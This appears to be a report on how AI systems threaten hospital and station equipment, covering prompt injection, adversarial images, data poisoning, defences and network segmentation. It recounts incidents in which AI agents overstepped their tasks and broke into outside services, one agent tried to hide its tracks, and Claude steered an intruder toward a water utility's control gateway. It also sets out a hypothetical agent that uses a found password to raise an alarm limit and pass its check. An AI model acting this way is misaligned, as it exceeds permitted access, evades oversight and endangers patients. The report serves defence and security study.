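An adversarial image is a picture altered so that a model misclassifies it. The change may be a printed pattern with no words, or pixel changes too small for a person to notice. Burbano and colleagues point out that small pixel changes often fail in real conditions because of noise and changing surroundings, and that the effectiveness of printed patterns depends on their size and the viewing angle. Readable signs avoid some of these problems.

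Poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker alters a model's training data. At the ECR session, speakers cited a study in which a language model produced more harmful medical content when misinformation made up 0.001% of its training data, yet still passed every benchmark. The figure comes from a news account and concerns medical text, so it is weak evidence of how much false data would corrupt a ventilation optimiser. Renato Cuocolo of the University of Salerno told the session that a poisoned model needs retraining and revalidation, which costs roughly ten times as much as patching ordinary software.

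| Manipulation | Hospital example | Access the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | A maintenance ticket that contains an instruction | A way to place text where the AI system will read it |
| False sensor value | A pressure reading that hides a fault | The sensor, the network that carries its readings, or the database that stores them |
| Adversarial image | A printed pattern that stops a camera system from recognising a person | A place in the camera's view or access to the image file, and usually a way to test the pattern on the same or a similar model |
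| Poisoned training data | Altered past readings that teach an optimiser to supply too little air | The training data, before the developer uses it |

### Filters and warnings

The simplest defence is to remove or flag suspicious text before a model acts on it. Samarakoon and colleagues tried three versions with their sorting task: adding a warning to ignore text in the scene, asking the same model to check its plan in a separate call, and using software to find and cover text in the picture. The table gives the share of attacks that still succeeded.

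| Defence | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.0% | 29.4% | 5.0% |
| Warning | 6.7% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Second check | 4.1% | 2.9% | 0.0% |
| Text covered | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The averages understate an attacker's chances, because an attacker can choose the note that works best. Even with the warning, GPT-4o followed two of the notes in every trial when its command spelled out the sorting rules. The number of trials also makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The researchers tested each model on 180 combinations of note, layout and command, and repeated each one ten times with settings meant to keep the answers nearly the same.

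Covering all text worked perfectly in this task, where the robot had no need to read, but a hospital robot that delivers medicines has to read their labels. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes a driving model that wrongly turned right because of an advertisement, and also wrongly drove past a real "Road Closed" sign. The paper proposes comparing the text with the rest of the scene. In a simulated drone landing, this method rejected a misleading sign because there were people on the roof. It may not help in a station, where a false notice that a platform is closed could look plausible.

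Warnings also reduced the effect of false headers. After Avelar added a sentence telling the models to trust the image if it disagreed with the header, a late header overturned no more than 9% of correct detections. However, when a header falsely reported missing slices in a good pair, Haiku still followed it 95–96% of the time. A short conventional program that compared the two images without reading the header missed only one defect in 360 views, and a hospital has little reason to give a language model a question that ordinary code can answer.

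### Separating the reader from the component that acts

A hospital could use one component to read untrusted tickets and another to send commands, but this separation can fail. In the Gemini attack, Google had isolated the calendar agent, yet the agent's output carried the hidden instruction to a model that could call other tools. Nagaraja and colleagues tried a separate model call for each robot, which made attacks less successful but did not stop them. The second check in the sorting task had a similar weakness because the checking model saw the same photograph, including the note.

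Separation is stronger if the reader can pass on only a few kinds of answer. For tickets, it might return a room number and one category from a fixed list, such as "lighting" or "too warm". The visitor's sentence then could not reach the component that controls the fans. An injected instruction could still make the reader choose the wrong room or category, and the engineer would have to open the original ticket for any details the list left out.

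Avelar recommends a similar approach for image checks. If contradictory header data makes a model change its correct answers, the header should either be hidden from the model or come with a warning that it may be wrong.

### Lowering an agent's permissions

At the ECR session, Brendan Kelly of Great Ormond Street Hospital proposed that an agent's permissions drop to those of the author of whatever it reads. In the ticket example, the assistant would have the engineer's permissions until it opened the visitor's report. After that, it could do only what a visitor can, such as file another report, and the building management system would reject its command to the fan.

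This rule is appealing because it doesn't depend on recognising an attack, but it requires knowing who wrote the text and using software outside the model to enforce the limit. A stolen staff account would give the attacker that employee's permissions, and a ticket that quotes a visitor's email has two authors. The rule could also make the assistant much less useful, because one visitor's report among 50 tickets would stop it from making any changes for the engineer. Kelly's proposal, as AuntMinnieEurope reports it, includes no test of how often this would happen.

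Nassi and colleagues suggest a narrower version, in which the assistant cannot start other agents after using a tool that brings in outside data, or must ask the user first. They also suggest running a request both with and without the outside data, and asking for confirmation if the resulting actions differ. This comparison would flag an invitation whose hidden instructions open a window, but it would also interrupt an engineer who wants the assistant to act on a ticket, since the right action depends on the ticket's contents.

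Removing a tool altogether is easier to enforce. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an agent that can't send email can't be hijacked into sending it. Likewise, a ticket assistant without write access to the fans can't be hijacked into changing their settings.

An optimiser that controls the fans has to keep its write access and act on the pressure sensor's readings. Anyone who falsifies those readings can therefore influence the fans as much as the sensor does, unless a separate limit on the commands still applies when the model acts on false readings.

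## AI systems that reach equipment without permission

An attacker can direct an AI system to equipment that nobody authorised it to use, or an agent with an ordinary assignment can reach such equipment by continuing after it meets a barrier. Both happened with websites and servers in 2026. In the publicly reported cases, the AI systems did not reach patient monitors, station screens or building controls, sometimes because of something as simple as a good password.

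### The Monterrey water utility

In January 2026, an unknown intruder broke into the office network of the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, Mexico, one of several Mexican government organisations the intruder attacked that winter. The intruder used Anthropic's Claude for most of the technical work and OpenAI's GPT models to sort the stolen data. The security company Gambit recovered the intruder's files and asked Dragos, which specialises in operational technology (OT) security, to study the attack on the utility. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* draws on more than 350 of these files, mostly AI-written attack scripts.

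The intruder told Claude to survey the office network, and Claude found a server running an industrial gateway. The gateway passes data between the utility's equipment and its office systems, and staff can monitor and control the equipment from its web page. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude AI Guided Hackers Toward OT Assets During Water Utility Intrusion*, the intruder had not asked Claude to look for operational technology (OT). Claude worked out what the gateway was for, rated it a valuable target and recommended guessing its single password. It then compiled lists of likely passwords and ran two rounds of automated login attempts, which all failed. The intruder went back to stealing data elsewhere.

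Dragos found no evidence that the intruder got into the control systems or even saw what lay behind the gateway. But Dragos relied largely on the files that Gambit recovered, so it can't rule out activity that left no trace in them.

AI made the equipment more visible to an intruder who had shown no interest in it and little knowledge of it. Claude wrote a 17,000-line attack program from publicly known techniques and revised it as the intruder reported what had failed. Dragos estimates that this took hours instead of days or weeks, though it has no timed comparison with a human team. Dragos found no new techniques and nothing designed specifically for industrial equipment.

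A hospital may face the same kind of intruder. Someone who breaks into an office computer to steal patient records might not recognise the building management system, or care about it, until an AI tool points it out. The hospital can no longer count on intruders overlooking the server, so the server's password matters more. Although the password was enough in Monterrey, Dragos, which sells OT monitoring, concludes that owners should also watch their networks for intruders who get past such barriers.

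### A flaw in medical imaging software

In September 2026, AI agents broke into a university's medical imaging server. The attacker gave them a list of addresses at East Asian universities and one goal, to gain the ability to run commands on a server, and the agents chose the methods.

Amazon was able to reconstruct the campaign because the attacker had left a control panel open on the internet without a password, according to The Hacker News' *Attackers' AI Agents Found a Zero-Day in Medical-Imaging Software* (2026). The panel belonged to Cairn, an open-source program that coordinates AI agents to attack computer systems or test their security. Amazon linked the attacker to China with moderate confidence but did not identify a group or establish that a government was involved.

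The agents spent about 16 hours on a failed attempt on one university's database. Infobae's *Amazon identifica falla en un software médico, tomaron servidor en 11 minutos* (2026) reports 148 separate actions in that attempt. In another operation, they collected about 80 real usernames and tried more than 30,000 username and password combinations over six hours, none of which worked, according to Help Net Security's *Open-source AI pentesting framework Cairn keeps turning up in real-world attacks* (2026).

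The agents then found MONAI Label, a program that research teams use to label medical scans and train imaging models. It has no login by default. The agents discovered a previously unknown flaw in how it handled uploaded files, and they were writing files to the server about 11 minutes after they began mapping the program. They gained full control of the server in a later session.

The figure of 11 minutes is accurate but easy to misread, because it excludes the hours of failure beforehand and the extra session afterwards. More than 30,000 password guesses failed, and the agents got in through a program that didn't require a password. A human intruder might have given up on that network after the first few hours, so the agents' persistence may matter as much as their speed.

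The attacker intervened in one session to give the agents a route into a second university's network, which ran the same software. Amazon believes the attacker had used the same flaw to break into that network and set up the route, but has not confirmed this. It did not report any theft of scans or patient data.

An intruder who can change the labels on scans in MONAI Label, which is research software, could poison the training data of an imaging model that a hospital later uses. Controlling the software does not give an intruder control of a scanner. The developers corrected the source code on 19 October but, as of 21 November, had not released a corrected version for users to install.

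Other attackers also use Cairn. HuffPost Greece's *Reuters*, a summary of the news agency's investigation, describes a Chinese-speaking hacker whose agents tried to break into more than 1,200 websites and succeeded at more than 100 companies. A researcher at the security company NorForge estimated the computing cost at $5,000, or about $4 per attempt and $50 per successful break-in, so the hacker could afford to fail in eleven of every twelve attempts. Some of the break-ins were minor. The appliance maker SharkNinja, for example, said the agents had reached only a secondary page of user instructions.

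Most of the targets were online shops, but an attacker could add an exposed building controller's address to a similar list. Germany's Federal Office for Information Security has warned that Cairn and similar tools also work with models that anyone can download, according to Rotberg (2026) in *Cybersecurity First*. An AI company that bans abusive customers can't stop attackers who run such a model on their own computers.

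### Camera servers and public screens

Attackers have also tried to use other people's AI models. In the summer of 2026, the security company Symantec set up a decoy that looked like an AI model left open to the internet. Help Net Security's *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims' expense* describes how an attacker sent the decoy complete instructions for an agent that would look for new targets, steal data and passwords, and install software that generates cryptocurrency. The agent was to run for up to 100,000 steps without human approval.

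A day later, the decoy received a request from a different address to decode a hidden script. The script would have installed the same kind of software in a folder of a video streaming program that many smart camera systems use. The decoy recorded both requests but ran neither, so they show what the attackers intended but not whether they infected any camera server.

Cryptocurrency-mining software uses computing power, so it could slow the video on a small camera server even though it isn't designed to change the picture. An intruder with enough access to install it might also be able to stop the video altogether, which would be worse for a guard watching a station platform.

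The decoy received more than 127,000 outside requests. Most were searches for open AI models and configuration files, or attempts to use stolen keys. Attackers also look for Model Context Protocol servers, the programs that give AI systems their tools. If a hospital left the server from the ward-temperature example open to the internet, an outsider could try its tools directly, including the one that changes setpoints.

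The evidence about public screens is thinner. Rotberg, who writes for a trade publication on digital signage, says hardly a week passes without news of another compromised signage system. He blames unchanged passwords, old software and players that nobody touches for years after installation. But his article is an opinion piece, and he doesn't name any affected operator or show that AI was involved in any break-in.

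### Flaws in the devices themselves

A password can't protect a device if an attacker can exploit a flaw before logging in. Forescout, which sells security for connected devices, tested how well commercially available AI models could find flaws in ten software packages that such devices use to communicate over a network. Manufacturers build these packages into industrial, medical and network equipment. Help Net Security's *AI uncovers flaws in discontinued devices* (2026) reports that the researchers confirmed 99 flaws, 66 of them previously unknown. Siemens found that some of its APOGEE, Desigo and TALON building controllers were affected.

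The system first used conventional scanners to search the code for suspicious patterns, following 32 rules the researchers had written based on their earlier work. AI agents, built mostly around Claude models, then judged whether an attacker could reach the suspect code. Finally, the system tried to run the software and trigger the flaw, and researchers stepped in when it needed help.

Forescout compared the 90 hours this took with nine months of manual work in an earlier project. That comparison somewhat overstates the time AI saved, because seven of the ten packages had already been among the 14 covered in the earlier project, and the 90 hours exclude the time spent building the system. The automated analysis took only about 10 of the 90 hours, and people spent the other 80 checking the results.

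Much of that checking went into discarding mistakes, because about two-thirds of the system's 312 distinct candidates were not real flaws. The system also found only 33 of the 82 known flaws that the researchers used as a test, so a hospital could not take a clean result as proof that a device was safe. An attacker needs only one working flaw and can ignore the remaining candidates after finding it.

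Forescout estimates that all model use for the work cost $1,200 to $2,300, or roughly $12 to $23 for each of the 99 confirmed flaws. Even $23 is tiny compared with a researcher's wages. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Cuts Vulnerability Discovery from Nine Months to 90 Hours* gives a lower cost of $2.58 per finding, but that counts all 362 initial findings, including duplicates and errors.

In another experiment, Claude needed more help to turn a flaw into a working attack. Forescout used it to adapt an existing attack from one programmable logic controller (PLC), a small industrial computer that runs machinery, to another model from the same manufacturer. The work took 8 hours and 32 minutes and cost $535.74 in model fees, according to ITPro's *Security researchers warn of AI-powered PLC attacks in wake of Siemens advisories*. Claude followed several false leads, and a researcher had to point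 it to the relevant part of the software. Once the attack worked, Claude produced follow-up programs within minutes. Forescout concluded that "substantial barriers remain".

Those barriers are falling quickly. In Forescout's 2025 tests, 55% of AI models failed at basic searches for flaws and 93% failed to exploit a flaw. A year later, every model it tested could find flaws and more than half could write a working attack on their own, according to ITPro's *Brace yourselves for a vulnerability explosion, Forescout warns*. These tasks were presumably easier than the one in the controller experiment, which still needed an expert.

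Defenders can use the same methods. Antipov (2026) reports in *Google направит ИИ-хакеров на больницы и транспорт* that Google plans to use AI agents to look for weaknesses in hospitals and transport systems, and that its agents have already found flaws that could have let outsiders interfere with live services. But some of the products in Forescout's study no longer have a manufacturer that could supply updates to fix flaws, so their owners can only isolate or replace them.

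### From access to physical damage

An intruder who can send commands to a machine may not know which ones would damage it. Help Net Security's *What stops attackers wrecking industrial plants is knowing how* (2026) compares two attacks on Israeli targets. At a food producer, an intruder forced open valves in a refrigeration system and destroyed its compressors, and engineers needed most of a week to rebuild the system. A program designed to sabotage water treatment plants deleted itself because of a coding error, and its code for changing chlorine levels was unfinished. The article attributes the difference to engineering knowledge, which takes years to acquire, and argues that AI could now supply it.

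The Monterrey case supports only part of that argument. Claude recognised the gateway and explained why it mattered, but it never had to decide which pump to stop or which valve to open. Recognising industrial software from its documentation is probably much easier than predicting how a particular plant will respond.

An attacker also needs less engineering knowledge to cause harm in a building than in a chemical plant. The attackers who heated supermarket freezers to 50 °C only had to know that food spoils when it is warm. An attacker would need little more knowledge to switch off a fan in a hospital. Reversing the airflow in an isolation room while keeping its alarm silent would be harder, because the attacker would have to understand how the fans, the sensor and the alarm are connected.

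Attackers are also using AI to prepare attacks on industrial targets. On 19 August 2026, five US agencies (NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA) warned that unidentified actors were aiming AI-generated scripts, disguised as legitimate monitoring tools, at Siemens S7 controllers in the United States. The targets included factories, power and water systems, and chemical plants, according to NSA (2026).

ITPro's *'An evolution in threat actor capabilities'* reports that CISA considers using AI to write these scripts a new tactic that greatly reduces the time and expertise an attacker needs. But the activity was mainly reconnaissance and testing, and the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI notes that the agencies had not confirmed any destructive attacks. Most of the targets were controllers that their owners had exposed or protected poorly, so many would probably have been vulnerable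 to an attacker without AI too.

### The Booz Allen laboratory test

The consulting company Booz Allen Hamilton has come closest to testing every step from the edge of a network to a moving machine. In a study published on 6 October 2026, it gave two unnamed advanced models access to an isolated laboratory in Virginia. The laboratory imitated a factory, with office, intermediate and production zones, controllers from several manufacturers, a motor and a robot arm. The company gave the models the network boundaries and general directions, but no technical documents.

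The agents met the objectives in all eight scenarios. In one, they got from a breach at the edge of the network to the control zone in just over 16 minutes. *AI Agents Navigate Unfamiliar OT Systems and Move Equipment in Minutes* (Townsend, 2026) gives the same figure. In another scenario, within a few minutes, an agent found the robot arm, worked out its movement limits and protected zones, and moved it.

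InfoCom's *Η Booz Allen προειδοποιεί για ταχύτατες επιθέσεις AI σε βιομηχανικά συστήματα* (2026) describes how the agents tried to change what operators saw on their screens but mistakenly altered a version that nobody was using. They then checked the live connections, found the version in the control room and changed that instead.

The supervisory system already had authenticated connections to 14 devices, including every PLC the agents had identified. Anyone who took it over could send commands to those controllers without their passwords. They could also change the operators' screens so that a process appeared normal while it was failing. According to Help Net Security's article on industrial attacks, human attackers have already falsified operators' displays at American facilities. A hospital gateway that holds the password for every ventilation controller would create a similar risk.

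Firewalls, separated networks and security software delayed or blocked some of the agents' actions, but in other cases the agents found a way around them. A controller initially rejected a command to stop, and in one test a local-control setting prevented the agents from starting a motor remotely.

The test shows that current models can do the technical work under favourable conditions. A person had to approve every use of a flaw and every action with a physical effect, so the test doesn't show whether the models would do this work unsupervised. The findings are preliminary, and outsiders can't repeat the test with the same models because Booz Allen has not named them. The factory laboratory also had no patients or nurses, who in a hospital ward might notice a change before any alarm sounded.

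### Agents that exceeded their tasks

An AI agent can overstep a legitimate assignment without an attacker's involvement. OpenAI's agents did this repeatedly in 2026. The one that entered the Australian Medicare statistics service in June retrieved internal files, login details and technical information as well as statistics, according to ICT&health. *Health care's emerging risk* (Bettelheim, 2026) cites an analysis in which the agent also appeared to try to hide its tracks.

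OpenAI discovered the intrusion in August and informed the Australian government in September. Because the intrusion involved a statistics website, the delay was mainly a political problem. If an agent had changed the airflow in a hospital ward instead, staff could have spent that time looking for a mechanical fault.

The best-known case began as a cybersecurity test. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in a closed environment coordinated and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. They ran code on 41 components of its live dataset service, according to Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue*. Nobody had ordered the attack. OpenAI blamed misaligned behaviour, meaning the agents pursued their goal in ways their developers had not intended, and acknowledged that warning signs in the preceding weeks could have prompted an earlier response.

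OpenAI later notified more than 100 organisations that its agents might have bypassed their security, disrupted their services or affected their websites in other ways. Some agents had edited public wiki pages to leave messages for one another, and the pages had to be cleaned up. This may be the closest reported parallel to an agent changing a public display, although wikis, unlike station screens, are designed to let strangers edit them.

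Anthropic, Google and Meta instead traced their incidents to test environments that someone had misconfigured and left online. Their models were being used in security research or tests that should have had no connection to outside systems. In Meta's case, a model exploited a flaw in an outside service and changed another company's internal systems. Meta did not say what the model had changed.

The cause affects which safeguards would help a hospital. For example, a contractor might test a new optimiser on a ventilation system that everyone believes is simulated, when one of its connections leads to the real fans. The optimiser could then disrupt a ward's ventilation while doing exactly what the contractor asked. Checking the connections before the test would help prevent this, but giving the AI stricter instructions would not.

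Security researchers found signs that AI agents looking for information had explored the website of the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, and interacted with a statistics service run by the CDC. Neither case involved medical equipment. The Mayo Clinic said it had no evidence of unauthorised access, and the researchers studying the statistics service found no case of an agent obtaining non-public information, but the records in both cases were incomplete.

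An agent can also cause problems through access that someone forgot to remove. In 2024, an AI meeting assistant joined a doctors' meeting at a hospital in Ontario through a recurring calendar invitation. It transcribed discussions of seven patients and emailed a summary to all 65 people on the invitation, some of whom no longer worked there. Similarly, an agent with access to an old account that can write to a building management system could unexpectedly change how physical equipment operates.

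Chetan Arora, a software engineering lecturer at Monash University, told The Indian Express that monitoring should look for agents that are refused access and then try another way. He also warned that an agent's role can grow as its owner connects it to more systems, without any single change that looks alarming. A hospital assistant might start by reading room temperatures, gain access to maintenance tickets a few months later and then get permission to change setpoints.

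Monitoring can work quickly when it is set up to look for the right behaviour. In an incident that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, its system took less than 15 minutes to flag an agent that had contacted an outside chatbot from a restricted environment, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. In one of Booz Allen's scenarios, though, the models got from the edge of the network to the control zone in slightly less time than that. The settings are very different, but the comparison suggests that a hospital can't rely only on a person stepping in after an alert.

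### What an agent would need to reach hospital or station equipment

Two news searches found no confirmed case of an AI agent altering a patient monitor, public display or building control on its own initiative. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because such searches miss incidents that owners keep private, and a hospital may never learn that an agent caused a brief change in airflow. Searching regulators' incident records and maintenance logs would be a better test.

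Such a case would need several conditions at once. The table compares them with events in 2026.

| Condition | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|
| A task, an attacker's goal or an injected instruction leads the agent towards the equipment | In Monterrey, the intruder wanted data, but Claude recommended the industrial gateway as a target |
| The agent can run code or send commands over a network | OpenAI's agents ran code on live systems at Hugging Face |
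| A network path leads to the device or its gateway | Booz Allen's models reached the control zone, although firewalls blocked some attempts |
| The agent can work out what the device does | Claude recognised the gateway, while Booz Allen's models at first changed the wrong operator screen |
| The device or gateway accepts the command | Many controllers in the laboratory had weak checks on who sent a command, but a password stopped the attempt in Monterrey |
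| No independent limit blocks the action | A local-control setting stopped one motor from starting in the laboratory |
| Nobody notices and reverses the change before it causes harm | OpenAI took about two months to discover the Medicare intrusion |

No reported case outside the laboratory met all of these conditions. An agent that already has write access is much closer to meeting them, because the hospital has given it the tools, the network path and a password that the gateway accepts. It doesn't have to break in, but it still has to identify the right device, and it may run into a limit in the controller.

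Suppose a facilities manager asks such an agent to clear every ventilation alarm by morning. The agent has permission to change setpoints in offices but not in isolation rooms. One alarm comes from an isolation room where the pressure is too high. The agent tries to lower the pressure, but the system rejects the command. The agent then finds a technician's password in a maintenance file and uses it to raise the alarm limit. By morning, no alarms remain, but the pressure in the isolation room is still too high to provide enough protection.

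This example is hypothetical, but its parts are plausible. OpenAI's review found that agents had used exposed passwords and other credentials on outside websites, and the Medicare agent tried other routes when ordinary searches failed. The hospital agent could cause harm just by treating the alarm as an obstacle to finishing its list, even if it didn't understand infection control.

A patient monitor may let an outside system read its data but not change its settings, and most clinical AI so far has had this kind of access. To change the settings, an agent would need to find a flaw in the device or take over the software that manages it. A station screen is designed to accept new content from a central system, and an agent that places advertisements may already be able to use that system.

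### Alarmed and sceptical readings

People who find these events alarming can point out that the barriers to them are falling. AI models mostly failed to exploit flaws in 2025 but often succeeded in 2026. Agents now find unknown flaws in medical software with little human help, and they can try a thousand targets for a few thousand dollars. Some agents have ignored limits without any attacker telling them to. On this view, no physical case has been confirmed mostly because attackers have so far chosen other targets and most hospitals record little.

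Sceptics can reply that finding a flaw in a web server is very different from harming a patient through a ventilation system. Dragos wrote that it was not seeing autonomous AI attacks on industrial systems in its investigations, and that current models gave attackers no new abilities specific to operational technology. In Forescout's attack on a controller, a researcher still had to guide the AI. The agents that overstepped their tasks were mostly looking for information or trying to pass tests, and controlling equipment would not have helped them do either. Old passwords and exposed devices are also dangerous without any AI, as the supermarket attacks showed.

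The sceptical reading better fits the incidents reported so far, but parts of it are becoming outdated. Dragos published its assessment before Amazon found agents breaking into the medical imaging server. The break-in doesn't contradict the assessment, because the server was not industrial equipment, but it shows agents choosing their own methods against a real target. Booz Allen's test also weakens the claim that industrial equipment is too unfamiliar for general-purpose models, even though people approved the dangerous steps.

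The two sides disagree most about how much engineering knowledge an attacker would need. The need for that knowledge may protect refineries and water treatment plants for some time yet. It protects a hospital's fans and a station's screens less, because an attacker can do harm just by setting a wrong temperature or displaying a wrong platform number.

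## Separating AI systems from critical equipment on the network

Network separation works even when an AI model behaves badly. An agent that misreads a request, follows a hidden instruction or keeps going after a refusal can't change a fan's speed if no network path leads from its server to the fan's controller. Separation also protects against intrusions that don't involve AI. Its main weakness is that people often have good reasons to add connections over time.

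### Zones and conduits

IEC 62443, an international series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, divides a network into zones and conduits. *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* describes a zone as a group of equipment with similar security needs and a conduit as a controlled path between two zones. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published these principles in January 2026 with agencies from six other countries, as goals rather than minimum requirements.

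In the hospital, the building management system's server and the ventilation controllers could form one zone, the patient monitors and their central station another, and the office computers a third. For each conduit between zones, an engineer lists which machines may contact which others, and by what protocol. A firewall passes the listed traffic and drops everything else, including a command sent from an office computer straight to a controller.

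Simple firewall rules filter traffic only by address and port number (a port identifies a service on a machine), and NCSC treats such rules as the minimum between zones. A more capable firewall can also examine the command inside a message, so it could let an AI server read a ward's temperature but block it from changing the setpoint. If the traffic is encrypted, the firewall has to decrypt it first, so an intruder who takes over the firewall can read or alter whatever passes through.

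Bridged air gaps, misconfigured virtual networks and overly permissive rules can all undo the separation, according to CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026). An air gap is the absence of any connection to other networks. A virtual local area network (VLAN) divides one set of switches and cables into several networks through settings alone, so a wrong setting can join them again. These mistakes are easy to miss because nothing stops working, as when an engineer allows extra traffic through a firewall for a one-week test and forgets to block it again.

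Zones also don't restrict traffic between devices in the same zone. If the hospital puts its cameras in the same zone as its ventilation controllers, a hijacked camera can still contact a controller. Microsegmentation applies the same rules to smaller groups or single devices. For example, a pressure sensor might be able to contact only its own controller.

### The buffer network and the jump host

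The NCSC recommends placing a separate network, often called a demilitarised zone (DMZ), between the office network and the equipment network. For example, an AI server in the office may need past temperatures. The building server stores them in a historian, a database of past readings, and copies each new reading to a second historian in the DMZ. The AI server logs in to the second historian to run its queries, so its requests never reach the building server. Building protocols such as BACnet stay inside the equipment network.

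The buffer fails if its own machines are poorly secured. An intruder who takes over the copied historian can feed false readings to the AI or use the machine to attack the building server. NCSC therefore advises owners to keep boundary devices up to date and replace them before the manufacturer stops supporting them. Maintaining these devices is easier than updating the controllers, because an engineer can usually replace a firewall without stopping equipment such as fans.

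Technicians sometimes need to work on the equipment from outside. They connect through a jump host, a computer in the buffer network that is the only entrance for this work. A technician logs in with a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from a phone. The jump host then opens a session to the machine that needs attention and can record what the technician does. It blocks direct connections from the technician's laptop to the controllers.

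An intruder who takes over the jump host can use every network path that starts there. The jump host also can't check whether an authorised technician is entering a sensible setpoint. NCSC adds that the device someone uses to manage a system should be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. An engineer's laptop would probably not meet that standard if it also ran an AI agent that reads email from strangers.

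### One-way gateways

A firewall's rules are software, so a mistake in them can let data through in the wrong direction. A one-way gateway, also called a data diode, uses hardware to restrict data to one direction. In a common design, the sending side has a light source and the receiving side has only a light sensor, so no signal can travel back.

A one-way gateway lets readings and logs leave the equipment network but blocks commands, login attempts and even acknowledgements from entering, so the sender can't confirm that a reading arrived. If readings stop arriving, an AI system may keep using the last temperature it received unless someone has programmed it to check the time of each reading. Technicians also can't use the gateway for updates or remote repairs, so they need another way in, which may be less secure.

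NCSC stresses that a diode controls only the direction in which data flows, not whether the data is true or safe. A false pressure reading can still pass through it.

A data diode suits AI that only reads data from the equipment. An owner who later wants the AI to send setpoints back might add a second diode pointing the other way and connect the two with software. NCSC calls this an "anti-pattern" (a design to avoid) because the software on the equipment side then has to process untrusted data. For two-way traffic between networks with different levels of trust, NCSC describes a more elaborate arrangement, a cross-domain solution, in which hardware checks the structure of incoming data. Most hospitals probably wouldn't buy one just to adjust ward temperatures.

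### Controls on outgoing traffic

NCSC also wants connections between OT and outside systems to start from the OT side, so that the hospital has no open port for an outsider to try. But once a connection exists, data can usually travel both ways, as with Tridium's planned FoxC service. A hijacked server at the other end could include a command in its reply.

The hospital could also let the AI server connect only to the analytics store, the AI supplier's model service and an update server. If an agent on that server tried to search the hospital network for other machines or log in to an outside website, the connection would fail.

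This control fails when a permitted destination can pass data on. A cloud model is the obvious example, because the hospital has to allow connections to it and the prompts may contain confidential data. In their December 2025 guidance on AI, CISA and its partners recommend logging the traffic of AI systems, tracking what data each machine and account sends out, and inspecting prompts and outputs for data that should stay inside. They also want AI systems to have their own identity in the logs, separate from ordinary users and machines. If an AI server used an engineer's account, the facilities department could not tell afterwards whether the server or the engineer had opened a connection.

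### Pushing data out

When AI needs OT data, CISA and its partners prefer that the equipment network push the data out or that an intermediary in the buffer network handle each exchange. Both arrangements give the AI the data without persistent access to the equipment network. For data that has to reach business networks, they recommend one-way transfer and staging areas with audited contents. Any new connection for the AI, such as remote access, should use the existing buffer network or jump host.

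A lasting connection remains available to an intruder after the AI system has finished its task. If the AI system logs in to the building server every five minutes, anyone who takes over the AI system can log in too. If the server instead sends the AI system a file every five minutes, an intruder gets the files but not a login to the server.

CISA suggests moving only the features or summaries that the AI needs out of the equipment's network, which exposes less data but can hide a fault. For example, an isolation room might stay 8 pascals below the corridor's pressure for 58 minutes, then rise to 2 pascals above it for two minutes while a fan restarts. The hourly average would be 7.7 pascals below, which looks normal even though air flowed out of the room during the restart. A summary that also included the highest reading would reveal this.

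Sending data out of the equipment zone works well for forecasts and maintenance advice, but it doesn't address how an AI system should change a setpoint. NCSC says monitoring, analytics and business systems should observe the equipment but not control it directly. A hospital that wants an optimiser to run its fans must therefore either treat the optimiser as part of the control system and put it in the equipment zone, where the boundary no longer limits it, or keep it outside and build a narrow path for its suggestions.

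One such path would let the building server collect a suggestion from the buffer network when it is ready. The suggestion might contain only a room number and a temperature, and the server would reject any other content. NCSC recommends this kind of check, which accepts only data with the expected structure and values. The suggested temperature could still be wrong, but an intruder on the AI server could not use the path to log in to the building server.

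### Zero trust for equipment that can't check identities

Zero trust is the principle that being on the network should not by itself give a user or device access to anything. Defenders assume that an intruder has already got in and try to limit what the intruder can do next. CISA worked with the FBI and the Departments of War, Energy and State to write its April 2026 guide to applying zero trust to OT. The guide is mainly for federal agencies, but any organisation can use it.

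Many controllers cannot check who is connecting to them. CISA concludes that applying office-style zero trust to all operational technology is neither reasonable nor feasible. The hospital has to put the checks in front of the old devices instead, for example at a jump host that requires a second proof of identity before anyone can reach a controller with no password.

Office and OT logins should be separate, with no automatic trust between them, so an agent that obtains a nurse's office password can't use it on the building server. Operators can also set access separately for each data point in a controller. For example, an AI system might be allowed to change a ward's temperature but only read the isolation room's pressure setpoint. This is much safer than granting access to every point at once, but an old controller may be unable to enforce it. A gateway then has to enforce the limits,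 and anyone who can reach the controller without going through the gateway can bypass them.

CISA usually considers proof of origin and integrity more important than secrecy for messages between devices. A digital signature can show that a command came from the building server and that nobody altered it on the way. Encryption can add delay, and an expired certificate might stop encrypted equipment from communicating. BACnet, a common building-control protocol, has a secure version, but owners often leave such security features off to make equipment easier to connect. A valid signature on an AI system's command to set a room to 22 °C doesn't show that 22 °C is the right temperature.

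### A worked example with five machines

Consider five machines in the hypothetical hospital:

- an AI server that answers staff questions and forecasts maintenance
- an analytics store that holds copies of past readings
- a building server that supervises the ventilation
- an air controller that runs the isolation room's fans
- a monitor central station that displays patients' vital signs

On a flat network of five machines, each machine can open a connection to the other four, which makes 20 possible connections if each direction counts separately. Nothing on the network stops the AI server from contacting the other machines, though passwords may limit what it can do on some of them.

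The hospital now puts the AI server in the office zone, the store in the buffer network, the building server and air controller in a building zone, and the central station in a clinical zone. It permits three connections: the AI server can query the store, the building server can send readings to the store through a one-way gateway, and the building server can send commands to the air controller. The AI server can therefore contact only the store. An intruder who took over both the AI server and the store still could not reach the building server from there, because the gateway carries nothing back.

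Then a fan starts to fail. The contractor that supplied both the AI server and the building server wants to support them remotely, so its technician connects both to a VPN. Through the VPN, the two servers can now contact each other without going through the buffer network. If an agent or intruder on the AI server gains control of the building server, it can command the air controller too.

| Network | Machines the AI server can contact directly | Machines it could reach through another machine | Machines out of reach |
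|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | Analytics store, building server, air controller, central station | None needed | None |
| Segmented | Analytics store | None | Building server, air controller, central station |
| Segmented, with the vendor's VPN | Analytics store, building server | Air controller, through the building server | Central station |

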